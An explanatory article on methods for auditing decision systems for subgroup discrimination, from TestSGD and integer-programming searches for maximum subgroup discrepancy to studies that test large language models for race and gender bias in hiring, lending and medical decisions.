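Themis estimates a favourable-outcome rate for every subgroup defined by a set of features. Later methods look for one subgroup whose decisions stand out from the rest. Some test every subgroup description that covers enough people. Others search only where results look promising, so they may miss the worst-treated subgroup. The most recent method can prove that no subgroup in the data scores higher on its measure than the one it finds.

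### Testing every rule that covers enough people

TestSGD describes a subgroup by rules, such as "male, aged 40 or over, and Hispanic". It needs the training records as well as access to the model, and works as follows:

1. Divide each numerical sensitive feature into ten brackets of equal width.
2. List the possible rules for each sensitive feature. A rule for race can allow any set of races except all of them, so five races give 30 rules. A rule for age can allow any run of neighbouring brackets.
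3. Combine the rules, using at most one per feature.
4. Keep the combinations that cover at least 5% of the training records.
5. Generate people inside and outside each remaining subgroup, estimate the two rates to within a set margin of error, and rank the subgroups by the difference.

With two genders, five races and ten age brackets, step 3 gives 3 × 31 × 55 − 1 = 5,114 combinations, because each feature can also have no rule. On the census data, TestSGD tested 880.

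Zhang and colleagues tried the tool on eight neural networks. For each network, the table shows the subgroup with the largest gap and the percentage of people (or communities, or texts) that received the prediction in the first column.

| Data and prediction | Subgroup | Inside | Outside | Subgroups tested | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census: income above $50,000 | White or Asian-Pacific men aged 40 to 79 | 29.9% | 9.7% | 880 | 14 minutes |
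| Bank customers: will open a term deposit | Aged 10 to 89 | 3.3% | 41.5% | 34 | 2 minutes |
| German credit: good credit | Women aged 60 to 69 | 72.5% | 50.6% | 53 | 2 minutes |
| COMPAS: high risk of reoffending | Men aged 40 or over, Hispanic or "other race" | 20.7% | 83.1% | 1,590 | 15 minutes |
| Law students: will pass the bar exam | Asian or Black men | 84.5% | 99.5% | 17 | 18 seconds |
| Crime: high rate of violent crime | Communities with more divorced women and fewer white residents | 83.8% | 23.2% | 13,282 | 8.1 hours |
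| Wikipedia comments: toxic | Contains "gay" and "taoist" | 13.0% | 6.5% | 732 | 9.7 hours |
| Film reviews: positive | Contains "european" and "young" | 56.0% | 49.4% | 876 | 19.2 hours |

The crime data took so long because it has ten sensitive features, all numerical. For the two text models, generating new texts took most of the time.

TestSGD ranks subgroups by the size of the gap regardless of its direction, so the subgroup it reports may be the best treated. For example, the census network favours older white men, and the COMPAS network favours older Hispanic men, whom it labels high-risk far less often than everyone else.

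Zhang and colleagues interpret the bank result as discrimination against young clients, but the rule covers nearly every customer. The unusual group is the few aged 90 or over.

The choice of minimum can determine the outcome of the test. For the law students, the largest gap was 16.3 points with a minimum of 1%, 15.0 with 5% and only 1.0 with 10%. Black and Asian men were too small a group to meet the 10% minimum. Zhang and colleagues suggest that lawmakers should probably decide what minimum is reasonable.

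Some of the published counts do not fit the algorithm. For COMPAS, the paper reports that no combination covered 20% of the records. But the data has two genders, so either the rule "male" or the rule "female" must cover at least half the records. The paper also says that a combination may cover less than 5% as long as each rule in it covers 5%, which contradicts its own definition.

Zhang and colleagues also used the results to retrain the networks. They generated more members of the reported subgroup, kept those who received the subgroup's less common prediction, and added them to the training data. For COMPAS, this reduced the gap from 62.4 points to 4.2, while accuracy fell only from 79.0% to 78.5%. However, the gap narrowed because the network treated the favoured group worse: it labelled 80.9% of the older Hispanic men as high-risk, up from 20.7%, while the rate for everyone else rose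 slightly. Among the law students, retraining helped the disadvantaged group, whose predicted pass rate rose from 84.5% to 92.3%.

### One group against everyone else

Comparing a subgroup with everyone else gives a different number from the group score. If four subgroups of equal size have approval rates of 90%, 60%, 60% and 30%, the group score is 0.6. The other three subgroups average 70%, so the gap between the lowest subgroup and everyone else is 0.4.

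If the rates are 80%, 80%, 20% and 20%, the group score is again 0.6. Each low subgroup alone differs from everyone else by 0.4, but the two combined differ from the rest by 0.6. TestSGD can find such a pair if the two subgroups differ in only one feature, because a rule can join several values of a feature, as in "Hispanic or other race". Themis would report one low subgroup and one high one, which doesn't show that the problem affects half the population.

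The gap between a subgroup and everyone else also has a simple relation to the size-weighted gap of Kearns and colleagues. If the subgroup has a share s of the population and differs from everyone else by d, then

size-weighted gap = s(1 − s) × d.

The formula gives the same result for a subgroup and for the people outside it, so a rule that covers nearly everyone gets a low score. If 0.1% of the bank's customers were 90 or over, the 38-point gap would have a size-weighted value of 0.0004. A subgroup with 5% of the records and COMPAS's gap of 62.4 points would have a value of 0.03.

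### Auditing as a learning problem

Kearns and colleagues search for the subgroup with the largest gap, weighted by the subgroup's size. Their auditor needs only each person's protected features and the model's decision.

The idea is to predict the model's decisions from the protected features alone. If a simple rule can do this better than guessing, then the rule describes a subgroup that the model treats differently. Take the lender that approves all green men and purple women and denies everyone else. The rule "approved if a green man, otherwise denied" is right about three quarters of the applicants, since its only mistakes are the purple women. When the overall approval rate is one half, as it is here,

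accuracy of the rule = ½ + 2 × size-weighted gap.

The green men's size-weighted gap is 0.125, which gives ½ + 0.25 = 0.75. The most accurate rule therefore identifies the subgroup with the largest gap. (If the model treats the subgroup worse than average, the rule predicts a denial for its members.)

For other approval rates, the auditor can give each approved person a value of 1 minus the overall approval rate, and each denied person a value of 0 minus that rate. Adding up the values in a subgroup and dividing by the total number of people gives the subgroup's size-weighted gap. The auditor then needs to learn the rule that picks out the subgroup with the largest sum. To find the subgroup with the lowest sum, the auditor reverses all the signs.

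Auditing is hard because the connection also works in the other direction. A fast auditor that always succeeded could serve as a fast method for agnostic learning, which means finding nearly the best rule in a class when no rule fits perfectly. Complexity theorists have strong reasons to think that no such method exists, even for simple combinations of yes-or-no features. The lender that approves applicants whose ten features add up to an even number gives some intuition for the difficulty. A rule that uses only nine of the ten features predicts the lender's decisions no better than a coin toss, so testing a partly correct rule doesn't reveal that it is close to the right one.

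The hardness result applies to the worst case. Kearns and colleagues show that if a learning method works on a particular dataset, it can also audit decisions on that dataset. They use linear regression, which predicts each person's value as a weighted sum of the protected features. The subgroup is everyone with a positive prediction.

This is fast, but it can fail on very simple cases. For the lender that approves green men and purple women, neither race nor gender on its own has any relation to the decision. A regression on those two features therefore gives both a weight of zero and misses the gap, even though a weighted sum with a cut-off could pick out green men. A finding from this auditor is evidence of a gap, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that none exists.

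Kearns and colleagues also train fairer models through a game between the auditor and a learner. In each round, the learner chooses a classifier, and the auditor finds the subgroup with the largest difference in false positive rates. That difference then counts as a penalty when the learner chooses again. The final model picks at random among the classifiers from all the rounds. One version of the game provably gets close to the best possible result in a polynomial number of rounds if both players can solve their learning problems. The version that Kearns and colleagues ran is simpler and faster in each round, but its guarantee holds only as the number of rounds approaches infinity.

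Zhang and colleagues compared TestSGD with this second version and found larger gaps with TestSGD, such as 62.4 points against 22.4 on COMPAS. The comparison favours TestSGD because it ranks subgroups by gap alone, whereas the algorithm of Kearns and colleagues also takes size into account and so may select a larger group with a smaller gap.

### Splitting people with a decision tree

*FairTest* (Tramèr, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2015) introduced a tool that looks for the circumstances in which a protected feature matters. The developer supplies records of users and the decisions about them. Some features are protected, such as race. Others provide context, such as income, and a third kind may legitimately explain a difference.

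FairTest builds a decision tree that divides users into smaller and smaller subgroups. As the OECD's *FairTest* catalogue page explains, the tool chooses the splits to make the association between the protected features and the decisions as strong as possible within the subgroups. It then tests the associations on separate data and corrects for the number of tests. The developer receives a report of the strong associations and decides which ones are faults.

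The demonstration loan program from Angell and colleagues is an easy case for this method. Race has no overall relation to the program's decisions, but splitting applicants by income bracket shows that race alone determines every decision in the bottom and middle brackets.

*Discovering Unwarranted Associations in Data-Driven Applications with the FairTest Testing Toolkit* (Tramèr, 2016) describes results from six applications and datasets. A health prediction program's errors disproportionately affected older people, and an image tagger gave people offensive racial labels.

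The tree chooses one split at a time. Matilla, Němeček and colleagues (2025) point out in *humancompatible.detect* that such a greedy search is not guaranteed to find the best subgroups. If a gap appears only after several splits, and none of the earlier splits strengthens the association, the tree may not make them and so may miss the gap.

### Adjusting the subgroup gradually

Bajaj and colleagues avoid testing separate combinations by letting people belong to a subgroup to a degree. Each person x has a probability of membership

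P(x belongs to the subgroup) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ·x)),

where θ·x is a weighted sum of the person's features. A small change to the weights θ produces a small change in everyone's probability of membership, and therefore in the expected gap between the subgroup and everyone else. The search can then follow the slope:

1. Start with some set of weights and calculate the expected gap.
2. Change the weights slightly in the direction that increases the gap, with a penalty if the subgroup is too small or too large.
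3. Apply another penalty that pushes all but the k largest weights towards zero, so that the description uses only a few features.
4. Repeat this 2,500 times, then set the remaining small weights to zero.
5. Put everyone with a probability of at least one half in the subgroup.

Because a weighted sum is hard to read, Bajaj and colleagues then train a decision tree to separate the subgroup from everyone else. They prune the tree as far as the size limits allow. The subgroup defined by this simpler description usually has a slightly smaller gap.

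The running time hardly changed as the number of features in the description rose from two to eight, while the time for an exhaustive search grew exponentially and often exceeded the limit. But following the slope leads only to a local optimum, where no small change to the subgroup's description reveals worse treatment. Bajaj and colleagues argue that this is enough for their purpose, because any subgroup they find shows that the model is at least that unfair.

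The subgroup found depends on which features the tester allows in its description. In the case studies, Bajaj and colleagues treated every feature as sensitive. On the census data, the method found that the model predicted a high income for 4% of unmarried people and 44% of married people. On COMPAS, the favoured group was people over 25 with at most three prior offences. A model that predicts reoffending can be expected to use prior offences, so this gap is weak evidence of discrimination. Restricting the search to features such as race and gender would have made the results easier to interpret.

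### Maximum subgroup discrepancy

None of the searches that follow a regression, a tree or a slope can show that a worse subgroup doesn't exist. Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy*, introduced a measure for which an exact search is often practical. For any two sets of people, it is

MSD = the largest value of |P₁(S) − P₂(S)| over all subgroups S,

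where P₁(S) and P₂(S) are the subgroup's shares of the first and second set. To audit a lender, the tester compares approved applicants with denied ones. The same measure can compare training data with a census, to find the subgroup that the data represents least accurately.

The example bank approves 6,355 of its 10,000 customers. It approves 50% of its 2,000 green men and 20% of its 100 green women.

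| Subgroup | Share of approved customers | Share of denied customers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green customers | 16.1% | 29.6% | 0.136 |
| Green men | 15.7% | 27.4% | 0.117 |
| Green women | 0.3% | 2.2% | 0.019 |

The maximum is 0.136, for green customers as a whole. Green women have the lowest approval rate but the smallest difference, because MSD, like the size-weighted gap, gives more weight to large groups.

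### Why the sample needed grows only linearly

With p yes-or-no features, there are 3ᵖ possible subgroup descriptions, because each description can set a feature to yes, set it to no, or leave it open. The number of people needed to estimate MSD does not grow exponentially with the number of features, even though the number of subgroups does.

By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a subgroup's share in a sample of N people misses its true share by more than t is at most 2e^(−2Nt²). The chance that this happens for any of the subgroups is therefore at most 3ᵖ × 2e^(−2Nt²). Setting this equal to an acceptable error probability δ and solving for N gives

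N = (p log 3 + log(2/δ))/(2t²).

Each time the number of subgroups triples, the sample size grows by the same amount, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of subgroups. The table uses an error of 0.05 and a confidence of 99%.

| Yes-or-no features | Possible descriptions | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1,280 |
| 5 | 243 | 2,159 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 3,257 |
| 20 | about 3.5 billion | 5,455 |

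Each additional feature requires about 220 more people from each of the two sets. A feature with many values counts as several yes-or-no features. The difference between two shares can be off by twice the error in each share.

Total variation, an older measure of the distance between two populations, adds up the differences over every full combination of values. The sampling errors add up too, so the sample it needs can grow exponentially. MSD avoids this because it uses only the largest difference.

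The theorem in the 2025 paper has the same form but larger constants:

true MSD ≤ measured MSD + 4√((2p + log(2/δ))/(2N)),

with a probability of at least 1 − 2δ. The guarantee can be quite loose in practice. The paper's largest datasets have about 5.8 billion subgroups. With 5,000 people in each set and a confidence of 99%, its method allows an error of about 0.21 for that many subgroups, even when the calculation uses the actual number of subgroups in place of the estimate 2p.

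### Searching with integer programming

Even with a sufficient sample, the tester has billions of subgroups to search. Němeček and colleagues write this search as a mixed-integer program, a problem with linear constraints in which some unknowns must be whole numbers.

For each possible condition j, such as "female" or "aged 18 to 25", an unknown uⱼ is 1 if the description includes the condition and 0 if it does not. For each person i, another unknown mᵢ is 1 if the person belongs to the subgroup. Two kinds of constraint connect them:

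- mᵢ ≤ 1 − uⱼ for every condition j that person i does not meet, so a person who fails any chosen condition is outside the subgroup.
- mᵢ ≥ 1 − (the number of chosen conditions that person i does not meet), so a person who meets them all is inside.

The program maximises the absolute difference between the average mᵢ among approved people and the average among denied people. The tester can also set a minimum subgroup size.

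A solver can find the worst-treated subgroup without examining every description. It fixes some of the choices in a description and calculates an upper limit on the difference that any completion of that description could reach. If this limit is below the largest difference found so far, the solver discards all those completions at once. When nothing remains to examine, the solver has proved that the subgroup with the largest difference found is the worst case in the records.

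Němeček and colleagues tested the search on ten datasets from the 2018 US census survey. Five compared Californians with different outcomes, such as people who earned more than $50,000 and people who earned less. The other five compared the populations of two states. The datasets had 4 to 14 protected features and about 14,000 to 379,000 people. For Hawaii and Maine, there were more than 400,000 times as many subgroups as people.

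The solver found the proven maximum within the ten-minute limit in all but 13 runs, which were on three datasets with many people and many protected features. Two general methods for learning rules, Ripper and BRCG, never found a larger difference than the solver did. The estimates from small samples were also much closer to the results on the full data than estimates of total variation were.

These experiments measured differences in the data, not in a model's decisions. For instance, the gap between high and low earners reflects actual incomes, so a model that predicted those incomes perfectly would have the same MSD.

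### Stronger audits and fairer training

In 2026, Němeček and colleagues compared integer programming with GerryFair, an implementation of the algorithm from Kearns and colleagues. Both methods searched samples of 50,000 people from the five Californian datasets for the subgroup with the largest size-weighted gap. To make the comparison fair, Němeček's team also let the integer programming solver use weighted sums with a cut-off, as GerryFair does.

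With a limit of 10,000 seconds, the solver consistently found subgroups with notably larger gaps than GerryFair did. GerryFair could therefore certify a model as fair when a worse-treated subgroup exists. For simple combinations of values, the solver found the proven worst case within ten minutes. On the full datasets, it usually came within 2% of its final result in a few minutes, but on the largest it took about 1.3 hours to overtake GerryFair.

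Simple combinations were also much easier to read. On the travel-time data, the combination with the largest discrepancy was "female and white", while the weighted sum had 18 coefficients.

Němeček and colleagues then used the search to train models. The solver first finds an accurate classifier, and a second search looks for a subgroup whose gap exceeds the tolerance. If the search finds one, the solver adds a constraint for that subgroup and trains again. This required at most 47 constraints, although some of the datasets had millions of subgroups.

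The gap in these constraints was the size-weighted difference in false positive rates from Kearns and colleagues. Some runs used MSD, but only to find the next subgroup. Using MSD as the constraint adds unknowns for every person, and the solver usually failed to produce a useful model in the four hours available.

The false-positive version worked better. The models stayed within the tolerance on the training data, with a modest loss of accuracy. On new data, the largest gap sometimes exceeded the tolerance, but mostly by less than half of it.

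Matilla and colleagues offer the MSD search in humancompatible.detect, an open-source Python toolkit. The user supplies a table of people with a yes-or-no outcome and names the protected features, and the toolkit returns the most discrepant subgroup and its score. It can also measure the discrepancy for a subgroup the user already suspects, or test whether that subgroup's outcomes differ from the whole population's by more than a chosen tolerance.

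In the toolkit's example, a classifier accepts the same proportion of every race and every age group but rejects all blue people under 18. The search correctly finds this subgroup and gives it a score of 0.111. The score means that the subgroup makes up 11.1% of those rejected and none of those accepted. A user could easily mistake it for an 11-point gap in acceptance rates.

The published run times come from Gurobi, a commercial solver, but the toolkit uses HiGHS, a free one, so users may wait longer.

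### Which method suits which test?

The methods differ in what they need and what they can miss:

| Method | Data needed | Subgroups it can describe | Small groups | Protection against false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TestSGD | Training records and access to the model | Combinations of rules, which can join several values | Excluded below 5% | A margin for each gap, but no correction for the number of subgroups |
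| Kearns and colleagues' auditor | Protected features and decisions | Weighted sums with a cut-off | Weighted by size | A bound for all subgroups at once |
| FairTest | Records with protected and context features | Branches of a tree | Each split leaves fewer people to test | Separate test data and a correction for multiple tests |
| Bajaj and colleagues' method | Records and the model's predictions | Weighted sums, simplified to a tree | Excluded below a chosen share | Size limits only |
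| MSD | Protected features and decisions | Combinations of values | Weighted by size | A bound for all subgroups at once |

TestSGD does not correct for testing many subgroups, which matters most when gaps are small. It estimates each gap with 90.25% confidence, so as many as 155 of the 1,590 subgroup gaps measured on COMPAS might be off by more than their margins of error. Such errors could not explain a 62-point gap with a 5-point margin, but the text models' largest gaps are under 7 points.

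For an auditor who has only records of past decisions, MSD seems the best starting point. Its subgroups are easy to understand, and a completed search is certain to find the one with the largest discrepancy in the records. If the auditor suspects that race matters only in certain circumstances, FairTest is a more direct way to check.

All of these methods are poor at finding very small groups. For the lender with the even-number rule, each combination that reveals the rule covers only about 0.1% of random applicants, so TestSGD would exclude them all. A regression would give every feature a weight of zero, and a decision tree would gain nothing from its early splits. An MSD search could find one of the combinations, but its score would be 1/512, or about 0.002, which most auditors would ignore.

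A tester with access to the software can combine the approaches. The tester first uses a fast search to find a candidate subgroup, then measures its gap on fresh random inputs from inside and outside the subgroup. Using fresh inputs avoids the upward bias that comes from picking the largest of many gaps.

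## Can the same test be used on large language models?

A tester can measure the group score of a large language model, the type of AI system behind ChatGPT, much as they would a loan program's. The tester invents applicants, assigns race and gender at random, and compares how often each group gets a favourable outcome. Measuring the causal score takes more care, because a language model can give different answers to the same application.

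### From an input schema to a template

A language model reads text, such as a résumé, instead of the separate feature values that a loan program takes. The tester therefore turns the input schema into a template, a text with gaps for the features that vary. The template ends with a yes-or-no question or a request for a score.

Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic built an early example in 2023, using short scenarios about decisions such as hiring and credit. Karvonen and Marks (2025) explain in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* that some versions of the scenarios state the person's race and gender, while others only signal them through names and pronouns.

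Economists used names in this way long before language models existed. In a 2004 paper, Bertrand and Mullainathan described sending fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names, as Gao, Jiang and Yan recount in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026).

### A test with random résumés

An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, ran a test of this kind on OpenAI's GPT-3.5:

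1. They downloaded 1,250 real résumés for each of 20 entry-level jobs and recorded the work experience, education and skills in them.
2. They built fictitious résumés by drawing each of these characteristics at random from the real distributions.
3. They gave each résumé a random name that signalled a Black woman, a white woman, a Black man or a white man.
4. They asked the model to score each résumé for the job from 0 to 100.
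5. They compared the groups' average scores, and the share of each group that reached a given cut-off.

This produced about 361,000 résumés, or 90,000 per group. Compared with white men, Black women scored 0.379 points higher, white women 0.223 points higher and Black men 0.303 points lower.

An employer who hired everyone with a score of at least 80 would accept about 35% of applicants. At this cut-off, the acceptance rate was 1.7 percentage points higher for Black women than for white men, 1.4 points higher for white women and 1.4 points lower for Black men. With four groups of equal size, the rates would be roughly as follows:

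| Acceptance rate | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 34.6% | 36.0% | 35.3% |
| Black | 33.2% | 36.3% | 34.7% |
| Both races | 33.9% | 36.1% | |

The group score is about 0.006 for race, 0.02 for gender and 0.03 for the two together. The score for race is low because a slight advantage for Black women over white women partly offsets the larger disadvantage for Black men. Even the combined gap would easily pass the four-fifths rule, since the lowest rate is 91% of the highest.

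Detecting gaps of this size requires large samples. At 99% confidence and a margin of error of 0.05, Themis would stop after about 604 résumés per group, far too few to detect a 3-point gap. Reducing the margin to 0.005, or half a percentage point, takes 100 times as many résumés.

Assigning names at random gives each group the same mix of qualifications on average, so a gap in acceptance rates must come from the names. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) describes how easily a test can lose this balance. In a side experiment with reworded instructions, the schedule for assigning names accidentally put Black names on weaker applications. Under one wording, applications with Black names received an average rating of 3.01 out of 5, against 3.43 for those with white names. When Vohra and Ravikiran distributed the names evenly across the applications, the averages were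 3.23 for Black names and 3.17 for white names.

An and colleagues published an extended version in the journal *PNAS Nexus* in 2025 that added GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3-70b. In their summary for VoxDev, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), they report that all five models gave women higher scores. They are inconsistent about how many models penalized Black men, saying "most models" in one place and all five in another.

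### When the same prompt gives different answers

A language model usually picks each word at random from several likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of 0, the model should always pick the most likely word.

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured how often a model's decisions change when it is given the same input again. They ran 16 invented medical cases ten times each and recorded six yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to admit the patient. The decisions differed in 8.7% of comparisons between two identical runs, with rates from 2.5% to 23.7% across six models. At a temperature of 0, three of the four models they ran on their own machines always repeated their decisions, but a model they accessed through an online service still varied.

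The randomness of a language model's answers causes little trouble for the group score. If the tester uses a new résumé and gets a new answer for every draw, the ordinary margin of error already includes that randomness. The tester only has to switch off Themis's cache, which would otherwise reuse stored answers.

The causal score, however, no longer works as defined. Suppose the model approves an application with probability p under a green name and q under a purple one. Two independent answers then differ with probability

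p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = ½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (p − q)².

The first term on the right is the average rate at which the model gives different answers to the same input, which Bellibatlu and colleagues call the instability floor. Only the second term comes from race. If p is 50% and q is 60%, the answers differ in 50% of pairs, the same rate as if both probabilities were 50% and race had no effect.

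Themis's causal test makes this worse because it tries every race and counts any disagreement. If a model ignores race and approves 10% of applications at random, four copies of an application, one for each race, will disagree 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴ − 0.1⁴), so Themis would report a causal score of 0.34 for a model with no racial bias. With six races, it would report 0.47.

One solution is to count the changes in each direction. If race has no effect, a switch from green to purple should turn a denial into an approval as often as the reverse. With p at 50% and q at 60%, about 200 pairs are enough for the difference between the two counts to reach twice its standard error. Detecting the same effect from its one-point contribution to the disagreement rate would take about 10,000 pairs. Like the group score, though, the directional test can miss effects that cancel out.

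To find those, the tester can run each copy several times, measure the instability floor for each name, and subtract the average of the two floors from the rate of disagreement between names. The result is the average of (p − q)², whose terms cannot cancel because none is negative. In the example, this average is 0.01, and its square root is the true 10-point effect.

A model's decision may change after any small edit to the text, including a change of name. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) measures this with 300 control pairs that differ only in punctuation or a synonym. The decision changed in about 5% of them, so a similar rate for name changes would be weak evidence of bias.

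### Results for newer models

Gao and colleagues gave the same test to 14 models. For each of 6,006 real job advertisements, they created four pairs of applicants. The two applicants in each pair were identical except that one had a Black-sounding name and the other a white-sounding one. They asked each model whether to invite the applicant to a phone interview. A similar test compared men with women.

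The table shows some of the results in percentage points. A positive number means the model favoured white applicants or men, and a dagger marks gaps that are not statistically significant.

| Model | Release | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 2.12 | 1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.35† | −5.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
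| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14† | 0.11† |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

Of the 13 models released after GPT-3.5-turbo, seven favoured Black names after correction for multiple tests, and the other six showed no clear racial gap. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' attempts to train out bias may explain the reversal. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, offer the same explanation for a slight preference for women and non-white candidates, but neither team tested it. Gao and colleagues also compared the newer models with only one older model.

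Gao and colleagues created applicants in all four combinations of race and gender, but reported only separate gaps for race and for gender. Their results therefore can't show whether any of the models penalised Black men while favouring Black women.

The pairs behind GPT-5.4-mini's tiny racial gap are also hard to interpret. In 871 of 24,024 pairs, only the white applicant got an interview, and in 904 only the Black applicant did, so the model gave different answers in 7.4% of pairs. These differences could reflect opposite racial biases for different jobs, reactions to particular names, or instability. Gao and colleagues set the temperature to 0 and treated the answers as fixed, so they have no repeated runs to help distinguish these explanations.

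Vohra and Ravikiran tested five more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They combined 12 applications with 40 names in each of three areas: hiring, lending and emergency medicine. None of their 36 planned comparisons by race or gender was significant after correction. In hiring, the models shortlisted 56% of applicants, and the rate was 0.2 percentage points lower for Black names than for white ones (95% interval −0.5 to 0.2).

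That interval is narrow for 2,400 decisions. If each group had received different applications, the standard error of the gap would have been about 2.9 points instead of 0.17. Vohra and Ravikiran avoided most of this error by putting every name on every application. An and colleagues needed far more résumés, but their results cover a much wider variety of qualifications.

*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) compared Black, white and Hispanic names for each gender, using 7,909 decisions from four newer models under several styles of prompt. In hiring, the differences between groups were statistically significant for four combinations of model and prompt. White men scored lowest in all four, whereas Black men scored lowest in An and colleagues' test of GPT-3.5.

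The effects were small, at 0.16 to 0.31 of the standard deviation between repeated answers to the same prompt. Morla and colleagues reported a substantial disparity in an earlier draft because they compared the range across six groups with the difference between two identical runs. Even without bias, the average range across six groups is about 2.25 times the average difference between two runs, for the same reason that Themis's group score grows with the number of subgroups.

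Dividing the gap between groups by the standard deviation of the answers can also exaggerate the gap when the answers hardly vary. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) reports gaps of more than two standard deviations, but some models gave nearly identical scores within each group, so even a moderate difference in points produced a large ratio.

### What does a name tell the model?

A name can suggest more than race and gender. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had six models complete sentences by choosing between two first names. Across 300,000 responses, the models tended to choose names that were white, popular, associated with older people and less stereotypically male. Age and popularity each had a stronger effect than race. A tester who compares white names with Black names that are rarer or associated with younger people could therefore mistake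 an effect of popularity or age for racial bias.

Social class is even harder to separate from race. When Morla and colleagues checked how models interpreted the names used in their test, the models recognised the intended race almost perfectly, but the social class they inferred also varied with race. A gap in such a test therefore reflects everything the name suggests to the model, including class as well as race.

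Models also favor some names over others within the same group. *Fragile preferences* reports that Claude 3 Haiku chose "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 82 of 128 direct comparisons. A tester who used only one name per group could not distinguish this kind of preference from a difference in how the model treats the groups.

Stating race outright avoids some of these problems but may make the model more cautious. Young and Matthews tried both methods with invented patients in pain in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026). In a first study of four models, no difference between groups remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, whether the prompt stated the patient's identity or only gave a name. The study was too small to rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions. In a second study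 of 17 models, none of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction.

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison, with 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. They signalled the user's race through names, explicit statements, dialect or earlier conversations, and measured how each signal changed the model's answers to the same questions. The changes were almost the same for Black and white users when the type of signal was the same (a correlation of about 0.98), but less similar for different signals of the same race (about 0.66). In GPT-5.2's legal advice, some signals suggested a bias in favour of Black users and others a bias against them.

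A real résumé can signal an applicant's group in several ways at once. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from résumés and added membership in an alumni group from Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, or from Georgetown or Emory. Even without names, models could become biased. A test that changes only the name misses this effect. It can also create a contradiction like the "female husband", such as a woman who graduated from a men's college.

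### Templates and real applications

A few templates cannot represent all the texts a model will receive. If the racial gap varies between templates with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, a test with 12 templates estimates the average gap with a standard error of at least 5/√12, or 1.4 points. Adding names or repeating prompts does not reduce this error. A standard error of 0.25 points would take 400 templates. Hartmann and colleagues, whose BAFA method reduces the number of queries an audit needs, warn that handmade templates often bear little resemblance to real use.

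Details about the job can affect the result as much as the résumé does. Karvonen and Marks first used simple prompts that included an instruction not to discriminate, and found little bias. They then added a company's name, a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates, even though the prompts still included the instruction not to discriminate.

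When a model compares applicants side by side, their order can also affect the result. When the models in Vohra and Ravikiran's study ranked four applications, the first one listed gained 0.11 places on average. This was about twice the largest effect of race or gender, although the data do not establish for certain that it is larger. A tester should therefore shuffle the order or present one applicant at a time.

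Presenting one applicant at a time also makes the test harder for models to recognise. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the earlier prompts and asked what they were for. The models described 89% of the prompts with four identical applications under different names as tests for bias, but none of the prompts with a single application. When the question was multiple-choice and included "a test of fairness" as an answer, however, some models chose it for most single applications too.

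Some uses of language models have no yes-or-no answer to count. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, had four models write nearly a million résumé summaries under names from different groups. The facts in the summaries stayed largely the same, but the evaluative language varied slightly with the name, mostly at the extremes. When another model used the summaries to make hiring decisions, its decisions were unstable in both directions rather than consistently worse for one group. Comparing average acceptance rates could miss this instability.

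### Do the studies disagree because of the model or the design?

The results depend on both the model and the prompts. When Gao and colleagues used the same design on a different model, the direction of the racial gap changed. Karvonen and Marks made the prompts more realistic without changing the models, and large gaps appeared.

The results for GPT-3.5 also suggest that the test's design affects the outcome. An and colleagues, who used a cut-off that accepted about 35% of applicants, found that the model favoured women. Gao and colleagues, who asked for a yes or no and got a yes for 91% of applicants, found that it favoured men. The first test therefore measures bias near a high bar and the second near a low one. The names and résumés also differed, and the teams may have used different releases of GPT-3.5, so we can't tell which difference reversed the result. The amount of detail about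 the job is a less likely explanation, because An and colleagues got similar results when they added a full job advertisement.

The direction of a model's bias can also depend on the task. Llama-3.1-8B had the strongest preference for Black applicants in Gao and colleagues' hiring test, but in Tonneau and colleagues' legal questions it was less likely to give Black users a favourable answer.

*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024), an older study, tested a different kind of screening, in which language models searched for the résumés that best matched a job. White-associated names had the advantage in 85.1% of tests, according to Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*. That figure is the share of tests, not the size of the gaps, so it can't be compared with the gaps of one to three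 points in the other hiring studies.

Even when a model shows no detectable bias, its settings can greatly affect everyone's outcomes. In Young and Matthews' second study, the same white male patients received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and how the researchers ran it. An audit of one configuration is therefore weak evidence about another. Young and Matthews recommend testing each configuration that a hospital uses.
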